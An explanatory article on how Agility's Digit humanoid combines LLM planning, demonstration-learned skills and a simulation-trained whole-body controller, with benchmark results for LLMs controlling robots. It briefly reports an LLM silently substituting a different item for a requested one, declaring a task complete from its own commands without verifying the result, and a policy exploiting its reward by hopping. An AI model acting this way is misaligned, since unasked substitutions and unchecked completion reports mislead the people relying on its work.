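# Agility Robotics' use of language models, learned control and the Agility Arc platform

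## Digit and the three layers of software that control it

Agility, known until March 2026 as Agility Robotics, is a company in Salem, Oregon, that makes Digit, a two-legged robot for warehouses and factories. Digit mostly moves totes, the reusable plastic containers that hold goods in a warehouse. It needs software to decide what to do, to guide its arms through the job and to keep it from falling over while it works. Agility's engineers once wrote all of that software by hand, but they increasingly use AI models, which learn their behavior from data or from practice in a simulator.

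### From research robots to warehouse work

Agility began in 2015 as a spinoff from a robotics laboratory at Oregon State University, and its founders were Jonathan Hurst, Mikhail Jones and Damion Shelton (Demaitre, 2026, *Humanoid maker Agility Robotics to go public through SPAC merger*). Hurst, a professor at the university, studied the physics of how animals walk and run, and helped develop a research robot called ATRIAS to test theories of legged movement. Contrary Research, which writes profiles of private companies for investors, credits Jones, then Hurst's graduate student, with leading the development of ATRIAS's control software. ATRIAS walked and ran outdoors but did no practical work. The company worked on balance first, and it was some years before ATRIAS's successors were put to practical use.

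Agility's robot Cassie, from 2017, was a pair of ostrich-like legs for researchers. Digit followed in February 2019, with a torso, arms, sensors and more computing power. In Agility Robotics' *Meet Digit* (2019), Hurst describes the arms as useful for moving through the world (catching its balance, getting up after a fall, pushing open a door) as well as for carrying things. The company had home delivery in mind at the time. Ford received the first two production robots and began testing how Digit might work with self-driving vehicles to bring parcels to the door.

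Warehouses turned out to be the better market. Hurst told Demaitre's publication in 2026 that the company "looked at hundreds of applications" before concluding that "picking up bins and totes is an awfully good beachhead market." Amazon began testing Digit in 2023, at first for handling empty totes.

Agility adopted the shorter name in March 2026, saying it left room for new uses, services and industries. On 5 November 2026 the company's shares began trading on the Nasdaq, the day after it merged with a special purpose acquisition company (SPAC). A SPAC is a shell company that sells shares to the public and then merges with a private business, which takes its place on the exchange (Deutscher, 2026, *Humanoid robot maker Agility Robotics debuts on the Nasdaq after SPAC merger*). The deal and related financing raised about $465 million before expenses. In June, Agility had hoped for more than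 $620 million, but many of the SPAC's shareholders took their money back. According to Rojas (2026), in *Agility Robotics becomes first public pure-play humanoid robot maker*, about $164 million of the original $420 million remained in the SPAC's trust account.

### Why a walking robot is hard to control

Digit 4, the version at work in 2026, is 5 feet 9 inches (175 cm) tall. It can carry up to 35 lb (16 kg) and reach from the floor to a height of 5 feet 6 inches, according to Agility Robotics' *Digit By the Numbers*. Its legs bend backwards like a bird's, and its hands are closer to claws than to fingers. Hurst told investors that the company had "never set out to build a machine that looks like a person," ABC News reported in *Agility Robotics heads to Wall Street in a $2.5B bet* (2026). Digit has cameras to view its surroundings, sensors that measure the position of its joints and the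 forces on them, and an inertial measurement unit that measures its body's tilt and acceleration.

Pras Velagapudi, Agility's chief technology officer, says Digit has 28 degrees of freedom but doesn't break down the figure. Degrees of freedom are the independent ways a robot can move. An elbow that only bends and straightens adds one, and a shoulder that also swings and twists adds more. Research papers that use Digit give different totals. *Humanoid SRL*, an October 2026 paper that adds a third arm to the robot, counts 30, of which 20 are driven by motors. *Learning Humanoid Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2024), which used a lighter Digit than version 4, counts 36. The two papers differ because the higher count includes six degrees of freedom for the position and orientation of the robot's body in space.

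Those extra six are the main difficulty because no motor acts on them directly. An industrial arm is bolted to the floor, which absorbs the reaction forces, so its software can treat every reach as turning the right joints by the right amounts. Digit's body can tip in any direction, and the robot can steady it only by pushing on the ground with its feet or shifting the weight of its limbs.

Digit must constantly use power and control to stay upright, a condition that Agility Robotics' *Glossary* calls dynamic stability. If it loses power in mid-stride, it falls, whereas a robot with a wide, heavy base would stay where it is. Digit's safety system therefore keeps the motors powered during an emergency stop while the robot slows to a halt.

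Carrying things makes balancing harder. *How Agility Robotics crosses the Sim2Real gap with NVIDIA Isaac Lab* (Velagapudi, 2024) gives the example of a doorknob. When Digit grasps one, the contact affects every joint, and the legs have to balance differently. A full tote is a bigger disturbance. Digit weighs about 140 lb, so a 35 lb load is a quarter of its weight. Held a foot in front of the robot's center of mass, the load moves the combined center forward by almost two and a half inches, and the legs have to compensate at the moment Digit lifts it.

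### Three layers and one tote

In a 2026 primer on its use of AI, Agility divides Digit's software into three layers that run at the same time. The cognition layer covers the task, its steps and the robot's surroundings. The skills layer covers physical actions, such as how to pick up a particular tote. The controls layer keeps Digit balanced throughout. Cognition is the slowest layer and controls is by far the fastest. Agility has published conflicting figures for the speed of the controls layer, so the order is more reliable than any number.

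The difference in speed is a good reason to have layers, because Digit can pause before deciding which tote to fetch but has to catch itself immediately when a foot slips.

Digit's work for the logistics company GXO in Flowery Branch, Georgia, illustrates the three layers. Mobile robots, which are vehicles that find their own way around a building, bring totes to Digit. Most such vehicles cannot unload themselves, so Digit lifts each tote off and puts it on a conveyor. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026) reports GXO's count of more than 100,000 totes moved at the site. That count is evidence that the whole system works on this job, but it cannot be used to tell how much of the software is learned. The primer describes the layers in general without matching them to any one customer's robots, so the breakdown below applies Agility's general scheme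 to this job.

### Cognition

When a mobile robot arrives with a tote, for example, Digit's plan is to walk over to it, locate the tote, lift it, carry it to the conveyor and set it down. The layer that makes this plan also interprets the scene, so that Digit can tell the tote from the mobile robot under it.

Under the older approach, engineers programmed every action in advance, which worked well as long as nothing changed. Agility concedes that a person had to reprogram these robots when the lighting or floor changed or a new obstacle appeared.

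The learned alternative for planning is a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI model that chatbots run on. It is trained on very large amounts of text and can interpret instructions and write plans. If someone asked in plain language for the totes on a vehicle to go to the conveyor, an LLM could turn the request into the list of steps above. Agility showed Digit acting on plans from an LLM in a 2023 demonstration. An LLM on its own produces only text, so each step in the plan has to correspond to something Digit can already do.

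An LLM would probably have little to do at Flowery Branch, because the plan is nearly the same for every tote and Agility Arc, the company's cloud software for managing its robots, already coordinates the handoff from vehicle to Digit to conveyor. Flexible planning would matter more at a site where the work keeps changing, or where staff want something done that no engineer has set up. Agility calls LLMs "highly useful" in this layer, but the primer contains no example of a customer's site where an LLM plans the work.

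Agility also lists vision-language-action models (VLAs) under cognition. A VLA takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Given a picture of the loaded vehicle and a request to unload it, a VLA could produce the arm movements without an intermediate written plan. Producing movements is partly the job of the skills layer, so cognition and skills are less separate than a diagram of the layers would suggest.

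### Skills

To pick up the tote in front of it, Digit has to position its hands correctly, press with the right force, and adjust if the tote is heavier on one side or the goods inside slide during the lift.

People handle all this without thinking, but find it very hard to write down as rules. When Agility's engineers tried, a simple movement could take them weeks to program, according to the primer. Shelton (2026), in *Statement before the Subcommittee on Science, Manufacturing, and Competitiveness*, told the US Senate in March that a whole new application took a skilled engineer "many months." Neither the primer nor the testimony gives a current figure for comparison. The saving may well be large, but only the company's own claims support it.

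The replacement is learning from demonstration, which starts with a person controlling the robot from a distance (teleoperation). An Agility engineer sees through Digit's cameras using a virtual-reality headset and moves the robot's arms with a pair of handheld controllers. To teach Digit to unload a tote, the engineer unloads one this way while Digit records the camera images, its joint positions, the forces and the location of its hands. The engineer repeats this many times, varying the tote's angle or load.

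Engineers use these recordings to train a policy, a learned function that chooses the robot's next action based on what it senses and what it has been asked to do. Unlike a script, which would replay one recorded motion exactly, a policy can respond to a tote slightly to the left of any in the recordings if the examples were varied enough. The recordings also include the engineer's own corrections when a tote's contents shift, so nobody had to write a rule for that.

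The drawback is the cost of the data. Agility collects its own examples at its facility and at customers' sites, and describes this as its most expensive option because each example takes up a person's time and a robot's. LLM developers could train on text from the internet, but Agility points out that nothing comparable exists yet for robot movement. This partly explains why models that can describe how to unload a vehicle are much easier to find than models that can unload one.

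### Controls

When Digit lifts the tote off the vehicle, the tote's weight begins to tip the robot forward. The controls layer has to correct this immediately and keep correcting it with every step to the conveyor.

Velagapudi describes two ways of doing so. With a model-based controller, engineers write a simplified version of Digit's physics, which the robot's onboard computer uses to work out, for example, where the next foot should land. Another calculation, called inverse dynamics, uses the masses of the robot's parts and the properties of its motors to work backwards from the desired movement to the torque, or turning force, that each joint needs. The computer repeats these calculations continuously as new sensor readings come in. Velagapudi considers the method powerful, but engineers have to anticipate every physical effect that might matter, down to the friction of the floor and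 the errors in the joint sensors.

The other way is reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts a policy by trial and error to earn a higher score, called the reward. A simulated Digit tries a movement, gains reward for staying up and loses it for doing badly, and the policy improves over a very large number of attempts. This method suits this layer because success is easy to define. Training happens mostly in simulation, since a real Digit would have to fall thousands of times to learn the same skills. The heavy computing is done beforehand, on machines much more powerful than the one inside the robot.

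Agility has used this method to train what it calls a whole-body control foundation model. Developers train a foundation model once, on broad data or tasks, and then reuse it for many purposes; LLMs are the best-known examples. The same whole-body controller moves Digit's legs, torso and arms together and keeps the robot upright, whichever higher-level skill is running. Agility Robotics' *Training a Whole-Body Control Foundation Model*, a technical post from August 2025, compares the controller to the motor cortex, the part of the human brain that controls voluntary movement, and states that above all, "the robot must never fall."

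It is less clear how far the learned controller has replaced the hand-built one. Velagapudi wrote in November 2024 that Agility still used model-based control "in many cases." The 2026 primer presents reinforcement learning as the training method for this layer but doesn't state which controller runs on the robots at customers' sites.

Finally, suppose the goods in the tote slide to one side halfway to the conveyor. The controls layer shifts Digit's weight within the same step, and the skills layer adjusts the grip. The plan does not change, because the tote is still going to the same place. A slow or clumsy planner therefore need not make Digit fall, though it may well send the robot to the wrong conveyor. Weak balance is a much more serious problem, because a robot that has fallen cannot carry out any plan.

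Agility expects the arrangement to change. Its goals, which it has not yet reached, are to send new skills to working robots over the air and eventually to have a single powerful model that can take on a new task with very little extra training.

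## Giving Digit instructions in ordinary language

### The lightsaber demonstration

In December 2023, Agility released a video of Digit following a request that no engineer had programmed it to handle. The demo area had numbered towers of several heights and three boxes that differed in color and other features. Velagapudi, then Agility's chief architect, says in the video that Digit had information about the area but none about the tasks it would be given. Engadget's *Agility's Digit warehouse robot understands natural language commands thanks to AI smarts* reports that the request was to find the box "the color of Darth Vader's lightsaber" and put it on the tallest tower in the front row.

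An LLM worked out what to do, and its text appears on screen as Digit moves. The text goes through these steps:

1. Find out which commands are available.
2. Check which items and locations are in the area.
3. Match the request to them. Darth Vader's lightsaber is red, so the right box is the red one, labeled box2. The tallest tower in the front row is tower4.
4. Move to box2.
5. Pick up box2.
6. Move to tower4.
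7. Place box2 on tower4.
8. Declare the task complete.

The LLM produced step 3 and the order of the steps after it. Its training text included enough about Star Wars for it to connect the villain with a color, so nobody had to write a rule for that. Steps 4 to 7 use commands that Digit already had. The LLM selected the "pick up" command and specified a box, and Agility's existing software moved the arms and kept the robot upright. The displayed text doesn't include any joint angles or footsteps.

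The fixed list of commands keeps a bad plan from tipping the robot over, but it also limits what Digit can do. If a request needs an action that isn't on the list, such as opening a box, Digit can't carry it out, however well the LLM reasons.

The demonstration is weaker evidence about perception. Labels like box2 and tower4 suggest that the LLM worked from a list of objects rather than from camera images, though Velagapudi doesn't specify what information Digit had. In a busy warehouse, people or software would have to keep such a list up to date. The final check was also weak, because the LLM's text cites the moves it had ordered as the reason the task was complete. If the box had slid off the tower, a planner relying on that reasoning alone would still have declared the task complete.

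Neither Engadget nor Agility Robotics' *Embodied Artificial Intelligence*, the company's short description, names the model or states how many attempts Digit made and how many succeeded, so the video shows only that Digit could do the task, slowly, at least once. Agility called the demo "a glimpse at the future."

### Later demonstrations

Agility showed an LLM controlling Digit again at Nvidia's GTC 2024 conference. Agility Robotics (2025) mentions this in a single sentence, as one of its earliest such demonstrations, and gives no details.

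A better-documented demonstration took place in March 2025, during a keynote by Agility's chief executive, Peggy Johnson, at the MWC trade show in Barcelona. Johnson used an iPad and voice commands to have Digit put items of particular colors into a bin. The LLM was Google's Gemini 2.0. When Johnson mistakenly asked for a white coil of rope that wasn't there, Digit substituted a red one. "That outsmarted me," Johnson said, according to Mobile World Live (2025).

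The guess was reasonable on stage, but in a warehouse the same guess could put the wrong product in a customer's order. An LLM can handle a phrase like "the color of Darth Vader's lightsaber" because it fills gaps in a request, but this ability also lets a mistaken order go through unnoticed. A customer would probably want Digit to stop and ask rather than guess.

Johnson also described a more practical use for the LLM, which can now build a workflow from a voice command. Writing a program that tells Digit exactly what to do is otherwise "a laborious job for an engineer." If the LLM builds the workflow once, during setup, Digit could then repeat it without using the LLM again. That makes more sense for a job like moving totes than planning every trip from scratch.

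Digit's grocery shopping demo at GTC 2025, in the same month, looked similar but worked differently. An open-vocabulary object detector, a vision model that can find objects from a written description, located the items in the camera image. Software converted their positions to three dimensions. The order of events was controlled by a state machine, a set of stages, such as reaching and grasping, with rules for moving from one to the next. Engineers normally write those rules by hand. Agility Robotics' account of the demo doesn't mention an LLM.

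The same account, from August 2025, also shows a research preview of Gemini directing Digit's whole-body controller. The connection is at a slightly lower level of control than in 2023. The controller accepts target positions and orientations in space for the arms and torso and calculates how to reach them, so a model that can locate an object in an image can supply a target without information about Digit's joints.

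LLMs directed Digit in the 2023 video, at GTC 2024, in Barcelona and in the Gemini preview, but apparently not in the grocery demo. All of these were demonstrations, and Agility's accounts of them don't describe an LLM directing work that a customer paid for.

Agility doesn't depend on one LLM supplier. Johnson said in Barcelona that models have different strengths, "which is why we became agnostic," and that the company wants to swap in whichever works best for a given use. Keeping the LLM separate from the rest of the software makes this easier, because a new model needs only the list of commands or the format for a target.

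### What happens without a separate controller

The best test of this separation comes from outside Agility. In *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave twelve models control of several robots, most of them simulated. They compared four ways of connecting a model to a robot. The model could set the motor forces itself, write a program to set them, train a policy by reinforcement learning, or give high-level commands to a policy that already worked.

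Their humanoid was a simulated Unitree G1, which has 29 degrees of freedom. Without a ready-made policy, no model ever got it to stand up from a collapsed position. Newer models did somewhat better than older ones at keeping it balanced when it started upright.

The models were also too slow to keep a legged robot balanced in real time, making 0.2 to 0.4 decisions a second when the task takes about 83. The researchers removed this problem by pausing the simulator between decisions, but the G1 still didn't get up. Programs written by the models can run fast enough on their own, but none of them got the G1 to its feet either.

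The models still struggled in another test that did not require balance. They moved a simulated arm, fixed at its base, to do kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. They saw camera images and received force readings after every movement. Success rates ranged from 0 to 5.5% over 200 attempts per model, and Claude Mythos Preview did best. Newer models often reached the right object and sometimes grasped it, but rarely finished the task.

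The researchers then added MolmoAct, a VLA that proposed each arm movement for the LLM to accept, change or replace. Every LLM did much better with MolmoAct than without it, but worse than MolmoAct alone. Mythos Preview in particular overrode movements that would have worked. On three new tasks that MolmoAct couldn't complete by itself, several LLMs beat it, though only Mythos Preview completed a significant share. A good LLM supervisor therefore seems most useful when the skill it supervises is failing, and it can do harm when that skill works well.

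Berman and colleagues conclude that the models they tested "cannot control humanoid robots without a pretrained policy." This is good evidence that Digit needed a separate controller as of July 2026. It is weaker evidence that adding one is enough, because the tests they describe with a pretrained policy used a four-legged robot and the fixed arm.

Even with a policy controlling the walking, the LLMs tended to lose track of where the robot was. The best scored 54 out of 100 on a set of eleven navigation tasks with the four-legged robot. Giving the model the robot's heading in degrees, as text, improved every configuration tested, while most of the extra visual aids made little difference. On a real four-legged robot, no model completed a loop of the office hallway. Grok 4.1 Fast steered the robot toward a glass door because the target table was reflected in it.

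In the 2023 demonstration, Digit's LLM had a name for every box and tower and a command for walking to each, so it did not have to do the task these models were worst at.

### How far newer models change the picture

LLMs have become much better at controlling robots since July. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), published in November by Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, also used a simulated G1. It tested models on ten household and light industrial tasks. Each model had five practice episodes per task, kept only the notes and code it had written, and was then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms and layouts.

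OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol with 41. Astra succeeded every time at fitting a part onto a cart brought by a conveyor, the task that sounds most like factory work. But all the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

The models controlled the robot as coding agents, writing and running programs. Artificial Analysis calls this "directly controlling a humanoid" but doesn't specify whether the programs could call a ready-made walking controller. They probably could, because every model, including the weaker ones, walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode, and four months earlier no model could get a G1 to stand up. Unless LLMs learned to balance a humanoid in that time, the 61 successes are evidence of better planning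 and handling of objects using balance software that someone else wrote, and they don't show that Digit could work without its own.

The case for letting an LLM guide movements has become much stronger for robots that can't fall over. The robotics company XDOF tested models on 16 tasks with real two-armed robots, running each task 30 times. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 41.2% of attempts, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months before, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). It also tied a knot and unfolded a T-shirt, which no earlier model had done in that test. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 as the top two robot policies, ahead of every model designed specifically for robots.

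LLMs are still slow and expensive to use with robots. On the hardest tasks of one benchmark with real robots, Playground found that the top LLM fully finished one in ten, at about 30 minutes and $115 per completed task. If progress continues for a year at the pace seen since September, Playground expects nine in ten to be finished, at about 3 minutes and $12 each. At the slower pace of the past two years, Playground expects about one in four. The faster projection is based on three months of results, so it could easily be wrong.

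These results raise the question of whether a list of ready-made commands is still the best way for Agility to connect an LLM to a robot's arms. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, Toropov (2026) compared several methods on a two-armed robot in two tests of 20 fixed scenes each. The easier test involved one object and one container, and the harder test involved several objects. When GPT-6 Astra chose among preset motions using text descriptions, it succeeded in 25% of the easier scenes. A conventional control program written by Astra succeeded in 60% of the easier scenes and 30% of the harder ones. When Astra guided the arms from camera images, it succeeded in 90% of the harder scenes.

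Toropov's test is small, and its results depend heavily on the quality of the preset motions. But it is evidence against the 2023 approach for any task where the right movement depends on what the object looks like up close. The image-based method cost about $5 an episode. At that price, moving the 100,000 totes GXO has counted at Flowery Branch would have cost $500,000 in model fees alone. An LLM that plans the job once and leaves the lifting to a trained skill avoids nearly all of those fees.

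*HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, September 2026), a project from Stanford and Caltech, is closer to what Agility showed in 2023, and its result is more encouraging. GPT Astra ran a real G1 by calling skills for walking, picking things up and opening drawers. The system stores images of places the robot has seen and reports to the LLM whether each skill worked. In a kitchen it had not been in before, the robot cleared up coffee bags and threw out spoiled milk and juice cartons. It also fetched medicine that was out of sight when the request came. The stored images and the reports of success or failure address two gaps in the lightsaber demo, which used a prepared description of the area and showed little sign of checking whether actions had worked.

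RoboColiseum, a simulated contest, suggests how to divide work between an LLM and a robot's skills. LLMs did far better than dedicated robot policies at following instructions and understanding space, but all four LLMs tested lost to a dedicated policy at complex handling such as opening doors and pouring. One model recognized a pot but gripped it badly until the instruction specified holding the handles, according to 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*. This matches Agility's division between cognition, which identifies the object, and skills, which determine how to hold it.

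### One model or several layers

For now, Agility keeps LLMs and VLAs in the cognition layer and treats a single model for everything as a long-term goal. It uses Nvidia's Jetson Thor computer to run larger reasoning models on the robot.

The autumn results complicate Agility's argument that robots have no equivalent of the internet data used to train LLMs. General-purpose LLMs now outrank models trained mainly on robot movements, so some of what they learned from text, images and code must carry over to handling objects. Playground suspects that AI companies have also been training their newest models specifically for robots, but can't confirm it from public results. Either way, the shortage of robot data may limit planning and handling less than Agility implies in its primer. That shortage is still a serious problem for movements that have to be fast, cheap and reliable.

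Physical Intelligence, a company that builds foundation models for robots, makes the strongest argument against layers. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Training General Robots for Any Task*, Karol Hausman of Physical Intelligence says engineers first tried to write rules for everything but found the world too complicated. They then divided the problem into perception, planning and control, and later trained a model for each. According to Hausman, the failures came from the connections between these parts. For example, a perception system would give the planner only an object's position, even when other things about the object mattered. Hausman argues that people don't pick up a glass in separate stages, so a robot's model should go straight from camera images to actions and learn its own internal divisions.

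Hausman concedes that early end-to-end models needed enormous amounts of data and failed when a task required common sense. Physical Intelligence therefore starts with a model trained on internet images and text, then trains it mostly on robot data. Its models have up to seven billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Hausman says the company has begun commercial deployments, but his colleague Tobi Springenberg adds that the models still can't handle a long list of rare situations.

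The lightsaber demo illustrates Hausman's concern. If the list given to the LLM had left out the boxes' colors, the LLM could not have found the red one, even with the box in plain view of Digit's cameras. But the example of a glass on a table is of little use for judging balance, where Agility has the best reason to keep a separate layer.

Boston Dynamics and the Toyota Research Institute have tried the end-to-end approach on a walking humanoid, Atlas. Boston Dynamics says the policy takes camera images, readings of the robot's own position and a written instruction, and produces actions 30 times a second. In one uncut video, Atlas folds the legs of a smaller robot and shelves them, puts face plates in a bin, then clears the remaining parts from another bin, stepping and squatting as needed. Early versions couldn't recover when a part fell or a lid closed, so the team recorded demonstrations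 of Atlas recovering from these mishaps and retrained the policy without changing the algorithm.

Yet two of the boundaries in Agility's scheme remain. Atlas needs a new written instruction for each of the three parts of the job, so the overall plan comes from outside the policy. The policy also sends its commands through the same interface as a human operator, and that interface relies on Boston Dynamics' model-based controller for balance. "End-to-end" here covers roughly what Agility calls skills, plus some of the footwork, because Atlas's policy specifies where the feet should go. Digit's controller receives targets for the arms and torso and takes steps on its own.

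Physical Intelligence's model also uses a form of planning. When told to clean a kitchen, it first breaks the job into smaller tasks in words, then produces movements for the next second or two. Both steps happen inside one model, so training can adjust them together, and the plan doesn't pass through a list of commands that an engineer chose.

The companies all use teleoperation to record examples, and all want general models that can take on many tasks. Hausman shares Agility's complaint about the lack of free data on robot actions, and expects working robots to become the largest source of such data.

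They disagree about whether people should fix the boundaries between planning, handling and balance in advance. For a robot that repeats one tote job, fixed boundaries have few drawbacks and make it easier to find which part failed. They become more limiting as the work gets more varied, because each new kind of object or request may need information that the existing connections don't carry.

Hausman and Springenberg argue that simulated data alone can't prepare a robot for the real world, and they rely heavily on experience from real robots. Agility also collects real demonstrations for handling objects, but it trained Digit's whole-body controller entirely in simulation.

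## Training the controller that keeps Digit upright

### Equations or practice

Agility has balanced Digit both with model-based controllers, which solve their equations hundreds or thousands of times a second, and with policies learned in simulation.

Equations need no training, and an engineer can inspect them, change one term and work out the effect. They work least well for contact between Digit's feet and the floor, because a leg swinging through the air follows different physics from a planted leg, which pushes on the ground and holds up the body. At any moment Digit can have both feet down, only the left, only the right, or neither. A program planning ten moments ahead would have 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible sequences of contact to consider.

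Engineers usually get around this by assuming the feet stay planted while the hands work. Agility Robotics points out that this essentially turns a legged robot into a fixed one. Digit then can't step to reach a tote at the back of a shelf, or to catch itself when the tote turns out to be heavy.

With reinforcement learning, engineers don't have to list the contact sequences, because the robot encounters them as it stumbles in the simulator. Velagapudi describes this as trading modeling effort for computing effort, and gives recovery from a lost footing as an example. Digit may lose its footing because something is pushing it or caught on it, or because the floor is slippery, and its sensors may not show which. A policy trained on all of these cases can learn a response that usually works without identifying the cause.

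In *Revisiting Reward Design and Evaluation for Robust Humanoid Standing and Walking* (2024), Van Marum, Shrestha and colleagues at Oregon State University tested how well different controllers kept a real Digit V3, an older version of the robot, standing. They used a falling weight on a rope to pull the robot with a set force for a set time. Their best learned controller outperformed the alternatives, including Agility's model-based one, and kept the robot standing in every test, even when the pull was 258 newtons (58 lb) for half a second. An earlier learned version had survived some hard pulls but fallen at weaker ones. The team had trained it with shoves lasting a fiftieth of a second, and fixed the problem by training with longer, gentler ones.

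The two learned controllers in that test used more energy per meter walked than Agility's controller and stomped loudly, perhaps because they always kept the robot braced for a push. Learned control may therefore reduce battery life somewhat, although these were 2024 research controllers and Agility has since trained its own.

### The 2025 whole-body controller

Agility's whole-body controller is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that carries information from one moment to the next. Sensor readings from the past half-second often show whether a foot is slipping or a tote is heavier than expected, which a single set of readings may not show.

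The network has fewer than a million parameters. *No More Marching* (Dugar, Gadde and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar controller in more detail than Agility's article does. Two of the paper's six authors work at Agility, but theirs is a research controller for Digit V3, not the company's product. The research controller has two LSTM layers of 128 units each, or roughly a quarter of a million parameters. It chooses a target angle for each of 20 motors 50 times a second, and simpler motor controllers, running 1,000 times a second, drive the joints toward those angles. If Digit's current software also runs at two speeds, that might explain some of the conflicting figures for the controls layer.

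Many teams train whole-body controllers on recordings of human movement. The results can look very lifelike, but the recordings contain few examples of some hand positions, especially at the limits of the robot's reach. A warehouse robot has to work at those limits, since the next tote may be on the floor or on a high shelf. Agility therefore generates its own targets. A program picks random positions and orientations, spread evenly over the space Digit can reach, and joins them at random speeds into a path for each hand and the torso.

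The policy earns more reward the closer each hand is to its target in position and angle. Agility's article prints no formula. A reward of this kind could look like the following, which is an illustration and not Agility's own:

r = exp(−(d/10)² − (a/30)²)

Here d is the hand's distance from its target in centimeters and a is its error in angle in degrees. A hand exactly on target earns 1, while a hand 5 cm off earns 0.78 and a hand 20 cm off earns only 0.02. The formula has no term for balance, but a fallen robot can't keep its hands on their targets. Dugar and colleagues also end a practice run when the robot's body drops below 40 cm, so a policy that lets the robot fall loses all the reward it could still have earned in that run.

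Agility trains the network in Isaac Sim, Nvidia's physics simulator, for "decades of simulated time over three or four days." Thirty years in three and a half days, for example, would be about 3,100 times real time. Training can go that fast because thousands of simulated robots can practice in parallel and contribute to the same policy. Dugar and colleagues ran 4,096 at once in Isaac Lab, Nvidia's robot-learning software, which is built on Isaac Sim. With that many copies, each would need to run at only about three-quarters of real speed to reach a combined thirty years in the same time.

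Agility's figure is also plausible by other measures. Johnson, its chief executive, mentions "tens of thousands of parallel scenarios" in AWS's *How Agility Robotics scales AI model training for next-generation humanoid robots* (2025). Nvidia reports that Isaac Lab simulates 135,000 frames a second for humanoid walking. If each frame is one decision by a controller that makes 50 decisions a second, the simulation runs at 2,700 times real time.

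Agility then puts the finished policy on the robot with no further training, which engineers call zero-shot transfer. A real Digit won't exactly match the simulated one, so Dugar and colleagues varied the masses of the simulated robot's parts, along with joint stiffness, floor friction, sensor noise and motor delay. A policy that can handle all these variations is more likely to work on the real robot.

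### Positions instead of speeds and joint angles

Agility trains Digit to go to a point and stay there, whereas most learned walking controllers follow a speed and a direction. Those controllers are easier to train because the reward is more forgiving.

Suppose something shoves Digit a foot to the left while it stands at a conveyor. If the controller's only target is zero speed, it meets that target once the robot stops moving, and Digit stays a foot out of place until a person or another program corrects it. If the target is a position, the shove creates a one-foot error and Digit walks back.

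Small errors in speed also add up. When van Marum and colleagues commanded 1 meter per second for ten seconds, Agility's model-based controller averaged 0.74 and one of the learned controllers averaged 1.13. At those speeds, the robot would have walked 7.4 meters with the first controller and 11.3 with the second instead of 10, a difference of almost four meters.

Dugar and colleagues trained their controller on positions, with a reward that they did publish. They imagine a ring of points around the robot, one meter in radius, and a matching ring at the destination. The reward depends on D, the average squared distance between matching points:

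D = x² + 2(1 − cos θ), r = exp(−0.2 D)

x is the robot's distance from the destination in meters, and θ is how far it still has to turn. A robot one meter away and facing the right way receives a reward of 0.82. If it also has to turn 90 degrees, it receives 0.55. When the researchers rewarded position and direction separately, the robot tended to correct one and then the other, stopping to turn. With the combined reward, it turned as it walked. In simulation, it used 37% less energy, 44% less time and 33% fewer steps than with a hand-tuned version of Agility's model-based controller.

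The drawback of position targets is that Digit must constantly estimate where it is. If the estimate drifts, so does the robot.

The targets for the arms are also positions in space, such as a tote handle 60 cm ahead and 90 cm above the floor. To supply joint angles instead, a person or an LLM would need a model of Digit's whole body, because the correct shoulder angle depends on the elbow, the lean of the torso and where the feet are. A person could supply joint angles by wearing a motion-capture suit, but software would then have to convert human joint angles into Digit's.

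### Slipping on real floors

Agility started using Isaac Lab in early 2023. Velagapudi recalls that with some early policies, the robot walked "confidently and robustly" in simulation but would "slip and slide around wildly" on a real floor. This difference between the robot's behavior in simulation and in the real world is a sim-to-real gap.

The trouble was in the toes. Digit lands on a toe plate at every step, and a tiny difference in how the plate lands can decide whether it grips or slips, which then changes where the torso ends up. Over six months, Agility's engineers found several causes:

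- The simulator used simplified shapes to calculate contact with the ground.
- It was inaccurate about how energy passes through Digit's motors and transmissions.
- Its calculations became unstable for the closed loops formed by the rods that connect the toe plates to the lower leg.

Adding a reward for not slipping would have been a quicker fix. Velagapudi compares such rewards to duct tape. They hide the cause of the problem, accumulate, and make the policy behave unpredictably when engineers add another. After correcting the simulator, Agility could replace many rewards, such as one for standing up straighter, with "a handful" for goals such as low energy use and symmetry.

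Adding reward terms is sometimes the right fix, though. When van Marum and colleagues rewarded only speed and body orientation, their simulated Digit hopped with both feet together. The problem was in the reward, since hopping satisfied it, so they added a term for having one foot on the ground at a time. Agility's early policies, by contrast, slipped only on real floors, which suggested the problem was in the simulator. Van Marum and colleagues' final reward has about a dozen terms, so Agility's shorter list would be an achievement if it works as well.

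Agility also runs its policies in a second simulator, Google DeepMind's MuJoCo, according to Nvidia's *Humanoid Robot 'Digit' Powered by Whole-Body Control Foundation Model* (2026). The two simulators calculate contact differently, so a policy that depends on a quirk of Isaac Sim should perform worse in MuJoCo. The check takes little effort, but it can't catch a mistake that both simulators share, such as a wrong weight for the robot's forearm.

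Faster simulation has shortened the development and testing of a new controller, from weeks to days by Nvidia's account. In 2026 Agility showed Digit dancing, which Agility Robotics' *Innovation at Agility* credits to training that can add a new whole-body skill overnight. The dances start from motion capture, animation or teleoperation, and reinforcement learning in simulation turns them into movements Digit can perform without falling over. Recorded motion makes sense for dancing because the movement itself is the goal, whereas the goal in handling totes is to get the hands to the right place, by whatever movement works.

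### A very small foundation model

Agility calls its controller a foundation model, a term more often used for models thousands of times its size. It is small even for a robot controller. In *SONIC*, Luo, Yuan and colleagues (2025) describe a 42-million-parameter Nvidia controller for the Unitree G1. They trained it to imitate people, using about 700 hours of motion capture and 128 graphics processors (GPUs) for a week.

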